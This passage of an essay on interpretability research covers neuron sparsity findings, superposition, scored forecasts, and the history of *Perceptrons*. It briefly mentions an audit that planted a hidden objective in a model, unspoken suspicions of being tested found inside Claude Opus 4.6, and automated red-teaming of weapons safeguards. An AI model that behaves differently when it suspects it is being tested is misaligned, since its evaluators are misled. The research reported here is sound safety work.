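Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still grew about twentyfold. Even 21.5% is well above the 7.8% that Goodfire kept in its model.

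Part of that difference comes from how Goodfire counted. Its model has one expert block that is always on, which the researchers left untouched. When inneratom-ai included this block, the share kept under Goodfire's rule rose to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the required share to 12%.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. A router decides which experts process each token, so a neuron can look selective simply because it receives only a few kinds of token. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard statistical method, instead of the router, sorted the tokens into groups. The researchers have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

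These results show that evidence from a single model overstated sparsity. They also complicate Cammarata's remark, which 高 reports, that better models are easier to interpret, since fully explaining one prediction takes more neurons in a large model. Despite its title, the study does not test whether neurons have one main job, but the group plans a labelling experiment to do so.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises another objection, asking what texts Goodfire used and arguing that an explanation is valuable only if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. Neurons that look orderly on ordinary writing might behave differently on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens or puzzles with rules that the model must learn on the spot, and such unusual inputs matter most for safety. The BERT study found this kind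 of inconsistency when it moved from one collection of sentences to another.

Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 comparisons found dictionary entries easier to interpret than neurons, and that result also still needs explaining. 高 reports that Cammarata found the opposite, with SAE entries responding several times more broadly than neurons. Better tools should improve scores for both dictionary entries and neurons, so a fair comparison would apply the new agents to both, in the same model, without revealing which is which.

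### How the count depends on weak activations and on "one concept"

Much of the disagreement comes from two choices that researchers have to make before they can count polysemantic neurons.

One is how far down to look. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens. The strongest 30 have an average activation of 10 and are all about the *Titanic*. The other 970 have an average of 0.5, and only 40% of them are about the ship. The same neuron then gets three very different scores:

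| What counts | Share about the *Titanic* |
|---|---|
| Only the strongest 3% of activations | 100% |
| All activations, weighted by strength | 63% |
| All activations, counted equally | 42% |

Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related meanings rather than arbitrary ones. For example, a real *Titanic* neuron also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer to 97% when he counts only strong activations, based on small samples that he examined more closely.

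In Goodfire's experiment, the model predicts text almost as well without its weak activations, which is a reason to concentrate on the strong ones. This reason is weaker for dense models, which need a larger share of their neurons. An average over ordinary text could also hide the loss of a rare but important ability. Anthropic's SoLU models are another reason for caution, because their neurons looked cleaner but some features may have been hidden in weak activations.

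The other choice is what to call one concept. The examples in this dispute change sides depending on the answer:

| Neuron | Why it might count as one concept | Why it might count as several |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and cars | Both contain a V shape | They are different kinds of object |
| "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" | Each grew out of the one before | The first and last have nothing obvious in common |
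| Password cracker and Gospel | Both lead to the word "John" | The topics are unrelated |
| *Titanic* | "Boat" often comes next in its other contexts | Some of those contexts do not concern the ship |

These answers suit different purposes, so none is simply wrong. Someone who wants to know what a neuron contributes to an answer can treat "John" as one concept, but anyone using the same neuron to detect discussions of hacking will get false alarms from Bible study. Cammarata considers the exact percentage unimportant and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron. He says he restored a rough number only because early readers felt lost without one. That is reasonable, but it means the 90% should not be compared directly with the 1.7% of 2023, which came from a fixed formula.

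### Superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons

Both sides could be partly right if superposition occurs in one part of a transformer and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models close to their full capacity compress features in the residual stream, but not among their MLP neurons. She gives four reasons:

- Superposition in both places would create too much interference.
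- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
- Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it gained.
- When researchers split the weights of a language model into simple parts, they found fewer working parts than there were neurons.

The last reason depends on that method having found the right parts, which is hard to check. The second is easier to confirm. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, or one for every 112 neurons. If even a tenth of the neurons each add a distinct concept, the stream has to carry far more concepts than it has dimensions, and their directions must overlap. Readable neurons therefore make superposition in the residual stream almost unavoidable.

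This would explain why SAEs proved useful on the residual stream, where Anthropic and OpenAI trained their largest dictionaries, and why it was a mistake to assume that neurons needed the same treatment. It would also weaken the original case for superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* discusses a passage in which Elhage and colleagues wrote that the best validation of their toy models was agreement with what researchers had observed about polysemantic neurons. If those neurons have another cause, superposition in the residual stream needs separate evidence, such as the comparison of neurons and dimensions above.

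Linsefors's position leaves open how to explain the "social security" neurons in a Pythia model, which are still the best published example of superposition among MLP neurons. If the 2026 essays are right, these neurons are either not in superposition or an exception limited to early layers or older models. But Anthropic's 2023 finding that neurons stay polysemantic even when superposition is impossible supports the view that polysemanticity and superposition had been too closely linked.

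The answer matters for the goal of listing everything in a model. Researchers have to train a second network to get a dictionary, and they choose its size, whereas a model already has a fixed number of neurons. For Llama 3.1 8B, a complete list would have about 918,000 poles. AI agents could describe all of them, but ruling out dangerous behaviour would also require knowing what the neurons do in combination and what their weak activations contribute.

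## How dated forecasts about interpretability have fared

Most people who declared an obstacle gave no date or probability, so it is hard to tell whether anyone foresaw how the dispute over superposition would develop. A few forecasts about interpretability, however, were specific enough to check.

### Ten predictions about one paper

On May 5, 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out later that month, and Casper checked his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024). The question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* on Manifold, a play-money betting site, preserves his wording and probabilities.

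| What the paper would do | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the inputs that activate an entry look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Turn hand-picked entries up or down to test their labels | 95% | Yes |
| Show a hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
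| Show that a model loses unwanted abilities when an SAE that never saw them is inserted | 20% | No |
| Use an SAE's reconstruction errors to detect unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE entries | 10% | No |
| Find and fix a fault that the SAE's training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| Make edits that nobody had chosen by looking at the entries first | 5% | No |

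Casper then scored the paper against his expectations. If he had given something a probability p, the paper gained 1 − p points for doing it and lost p points for not doing it. It gained 0.26 points for the three successes and lost 1.00 for the seven failures, for a total of −0.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed. But his own probabilities implied that, on average, only one of the seven harder items would happen, and if they were independent, there was about a one in three chance that none would. The negative score is therefore weak evidence that the paper did worse than he should have expected.

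Casper's predictions were very good. The average squared difference between his probabilities and the outcomes (1 or 0), the usual measure of forecasts, was 0.022. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The task was easier than this suggests, though. He pointed out that earlier papers had already done the first three things, so anyone who expected the next paper to resemble the previous ones would have done well.

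The more interesting prediction was that SAEs would not yet compete with other methods on practical tasks. When a reader asked why the paper's steering experiments did not count, Casper replied that the researchers had not chosen the edits in advance or compared SAEs with existing techniques. AxBench made such a comparison in 2025, and the SAE did badly.

The Manifold question was whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten items by May 26, 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Users put the chance at 16% in April 2025, and the question resolved as "no" in June. Its creator presumed the answer was no and invited anyone who disagreed to make a case. The outcome does not show how many of the seven harder items researchers had achieved by then.

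### Goals with deadlines

Forecasts from companies that work on interpretability have been more ambitious. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei set a goal for Anthropic and made a longer-term bet. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, gave a date in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast, and told listeners to hold him to it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of targets from its safety roadmap, includes one that involved interpretability.

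| Forecast or goal | Made | Deadline | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" | April 2025 | 2027 | Open |
| Amodei: a reliable "MRI for AI" that can diagnose problems in very advanced models | April 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| Ho: "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out" | 2025 | 2028 | Open |
| Anthropic: interpretability adds "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" | February 2026 | October 1, 2026 | Retired on October 19, apparently met in part |

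Amodei's 2027 goal does not look close to being met, since Lindsey judges that Anthropic's tools are not yet reliable enough to be the company's main defence. "By 2027" could mean by the start or the end of the year, which leaves Anthropic either four weeks or about a year.

It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has succeeded. Nobody has a list of all the problems in a model, so nobody can calculate what share a method detects. Researchers could plant known problems in models and count how many their tools find, as Anthropic did on a small scale when it asked four teams to discover a hidden objective. But planted problems may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

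The roadmap goal was much easier because it only required interpretability to add something useful to behavioural tests. Even so, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in the interpretability parts and high confidence in the rest. When the company retired the goal, it reported that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model, included evidence from interpretability. It also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It did not directly say whether interpretability had revealed anything that behavioural tests missed, such as the unspoken suspicions of being tested that natural language autoencoders found in Claude Opus 4.6.

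Another goal on the same roadmap had a checkable target. Anthropic wanted an internal method that found ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It compared the two on eight questions and three generations of safeguards, and the internal method matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 cases. The interpretability goal had no comparable test, and Anthropic alone judged whether it was met. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), as updated on October 19, no longer contains a dated goal for interpretability.

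Ho's forecast gives a clear date, but it is unclear what he expected to happen by then. In the same answer, he said understanding networks might require rethinking their basic units of computation, so the result might not look like a list of features and circuits. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a Goodfire essay from the same year, was more careful, calling the timeline uncertain and saying success was not guaranteed.

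### Betting on open problems and small models

Prediction markets require a rule for deciding who was right, which should improve their forecasts, but the rules for interpretability have been weak. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* concerned a list of research questions that Neel Nanda published in December 2022, many of which suited beginners working with small models. The market counted a problem as solved once a table of the problems listed any work on it. The table listed work on 12 of the 200 problems when the market opened in July 2023 and on 29 by the start of 2025, so the market resolved at 14%. The result therefore measures record-keeping as much as progress.

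The most direct forecast about a small model is the Manifold prediction market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, which stood at 33%. It had only eight traders, does not close until 2055, and its resolution depends on what the research community generally accepts. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao suggests, without giving a date, that better measures of interpretability and steady work to improve on them could lead to an interpretable version of the even older GPT-1.

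A much larger Manifold market, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful…*, has 789 traders. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asks whether anyone will have found a useful pattern inside a language model that AI and cognitive science did not know about in 2006. Traders put the chance at 26% in May 2026. Yudkowsky will decide the answer himself, and he excludes methods that neuroscientists already knew. The curve that Claude uses to count characters might fail this test because it resembles the place cells in animal brains. The market could therefore resolve "no" even if researchers had learned a lot about language models.

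### Scoring the "engineering" announcement

In October 2023, Anthropic said the next main obstacle was engineering. It gave no deadline or probability, but the statement can still be compared with what followed.

Read narrowly, the forecast was that training dictionaries on much larger models would mostly require engineering. This was correct, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both trained such dictionaries by June 2024.

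A broader reading, that researchers no longer faced major scientific problems in understanding large language models, was wrong, as the challenges Templeton and colleagues listed in May 2024 show. Olah told the *New York Times* that month that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock", but added that many other challenges remained. Two months later, his *The Next Five Hurdles* (2024) set out further obstacles.

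Even the narrow forecast deserves full credit only if superposition was the right obstacle to remove, which the 2026 neuron studies dispute.

### What *Perceptrons* proved in 1969

The best-known declared obstacle in the history of neural networks is much older. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* analysed a simple kind of network that answers "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ. One thing it cannot do is XOR, which means answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. To do so, the weights w₁ and w₂ would have to meet four conditions:

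- Neither input is on, so the answer is "no": 0 ≤ θ
- Only the first is on, so the answer is "yes": w₁ > θ
- Only the second is on, so the answer is "yes": w₂ > θ
- Both are on, so the answer is "no": w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so this contradicts the fourth condition, and training cannot find weights that satisfy all four.

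Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons that first pass the input through a layer of fixed detectors. If each detector is connected to only a limited number of points in a picture, the perceptron cannot in general determine whether a shape is in one piece. It can determine whether an odd number of inputs are on only if at least one detector is connected to every input.

None of this rules out a network that learns its own middle layer. Suppose a middle unit h is 1 only when both inputs are on. Then x₁ + x₂ − 2h equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, which solves XOR. The difficulty in 1969 was that nobody knew an efficient way to train such networks. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university course notes, contrasts what was true with what many researchers concluded:

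| What was true in 1969 | What many concluded |
|---|---|
| A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot compute XOR | Neural networks cannot compute XOR |
| Perceptrons with limited detectors cannot tell whether a shape is in one piece | Neural networks are useless for vision |
| Nobody knew an efficient way to train networks with several layers | No such method exists |

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert wrote that, in their intuitive judgement, extending perceptrons to several layers would be "sterile". They said others should test this judgement, but it was a forecast about a whole research program, and it was wrong. The 1986 collection in which Hinton and colleagues explained distributed representations also described a network that learned XOR using a middle unit.

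In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that *Perceptrons* had demonstrated much less than readers thought, and that more than half of it consisted of favourable findings about what perceptrons could do. He conceded that it was misleading to suggest that one-layer networks were the heart of the approach. He also admitted that "some hostility" lay behind the research, along with a belief that money and effort were being wasted on neural networks. He remained unimpressed by the network that had needed 2,232 training steps to learn XOR, a task with only four possible inputs.

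### How the story of *Perceptrons* was told

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that researchers came to read the proofs as the end of neural networks because of the rise of symbolic AI. This rival approach programs computers to manipulate symbols according to rules. As symbolic AI gained institutions, funding and authority, the claim that neural networks had failed helped to justify its position. The meaning of the proofs was much more open among researchers who worked on the problem. People rewrote this "official" history again when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

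His doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), makes the stronger claim that scientists can always interpret evidence in more than one way, so a controversy ends when one side gathers more allies and resources. On this view, the winner's technical superiority results from the controversy ending rather than causing it to end. This goes too far for the theorems, which are true regardless of who has funding. The claim is more convincing about the step from "this kind of network cannot do it" to "abandon neural networks", which no proof supported.

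It is also unclear how much damage the book did. Hardt and Recht write in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that, in the dominant story, the book curbed enthusiasm for perceptrons and multilayer networks. They add that Minsky and Papert disputed this in their 1988 edition, arguing that work had already slowed because there were few new results. Minsky and Papert had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, but if they were right, the famous obstacle was mostly a label for a decline that had already begun.

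Exaggerated versions of the story still circulate. The online journal Triple Ampersand (2020) describes the book as "considered to have led" to about fifteen years without AI research. But according to Papert, the rival approach flourished in the decade after the book.

### Why the record is hard to read

*Perceptrons* is famous because the field overcame the obstacle it described. If networks with several layers had never worked, few people would now discuss the book. The same selection bias affects any list of past obstacles. Suppose researchers declare twenty obstacles and overcome ten. If historians remember eight of those ten but only two of the ten that remain, 80% of the remembered obstacles will have been overcome, compared with 50% of all those declared.

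A declaration that gives no date can't be proved wrong by the passage of time. Elhage and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2022 that researchers needed to solve superposition, but did not say by when. Researchers also tend to publish their expectations only after they have failed. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, a disappointed researcher argued that, if the field's methods worked well, it should already have mapped many interesting circuits in models with 7 billion parameters. This expectation would have been a useful forecast if someone had published it several years earlier with a probability.

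Researchers who name an obstacle often have a remedy to offer. Minsky and Papert worked on symbolic AI. Anthropic's team described superposition as the main threat and then developed dictionaries to deal with it. Goodfire sells interpretability, and its chief executive said in 2025 that SAEs had helped the field in "mostly resolving superposition". In 2026 its researchers argued that most neurons could be read without SAEs. Such interests are a reason to give more weight to tests by people who have no stake in the remedy. They do not make a diagnosis wrong, because the people who know a problem best are often the ones trying to solve it. Minsky and Papert had both studied perceptrons for years before trying to establish their limits.

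The meaning of "overcome" also changes. For Elhage and colleagues, solving superposition meant being able to list every feature in a network. Ho's "mostly resolving" meant extracting many understandable concepts, which is a much lower standard. Claims can become stronger still when people outside the field repeat them. Casper complained about a policy memo's claim that mechanistic interpretability had been solved. Readers attributed the memo to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had written that recent advances "have resolved" AI's black-box problem. Some readers blamed only the firm, since Anthropic had made clear that much work remained. Casper agreed that Anthropic had acknowledged this, but thought Anthropic's broad claims had contributed to the misunderstanding.

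### How well experts forecast their own field

Experts can make inaccurate forecasts about their own subject. Papert recalled that he and Minsky should have been exceptionally well placed to guess what perceptrons could do, yet when they tried to prove their guesses, they sometimes took years to confirm one or find a serious flaw. These questions had definite mathematical answers, so intuitions about the future of a research program are presumably less reliable.

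Some numerical forecasts about AI more generally can be checked. In a 2022 tournament organized by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave about a 9% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and skilled general forecasters gave about 2%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had badly underestimated the pace of progress.

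The few interpretability forecasts whose dates have passed do not show a consistent error in either direction. The unlikely successes on Casper's list did not happen, and the narrow version of the engineering forecast came true quickly. The overly pessimistic Olympiad forecasts do not justify concluding that interpretability forecasts are too pessimistic as well. An Olympiad has a marking scheme, and AI companies were spending heavily on models that could do mathematics, while interpretability has neither an agreed test nor comparable investment.

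### Whether AI research agents change the pace

All these forecasts extrapolate from a period when people did most of the work. Goodfire was using AI agents for its research in 2025, and the 2026 neuron studies relied on them to run experiments and write descriptions. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI as soon as early 2027.

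Past progress is a poor guide to future progress when the work is limited by labour. Researchers spent months studying ten curve-detector neurons. Even at one month for every ten, a team would need more than 3,800 years to study the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Thousands of copies of an AI agent can now share this work. In 2020 it would have been reasonable to forecast that nobody would ever describe every neuron in a large model, but that forecast would probably be wrong now.

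Other obstacles come from not knowing what counts as success. Anthropic's automated search for weaknesses in its safeguards took 24 to 48 hours to match what had taken people weeks or months, but its agents could check whether an attack worked. An agent that describes a neuron has a less reliable way to check its work. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that automated scores could be nearly as high for random networks as for trained ones. Agents that pursue such scores could produce millions of plausible descriptions without bringing a complete explanation much closer.

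Faster research may also fail to close the gap that matters for safety. Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and the same agents speed up both. If interpretability research and the release of new models both become five times as fast, researchers will meet their deadlines for today's models sooner but will have no more time to understand each new one.
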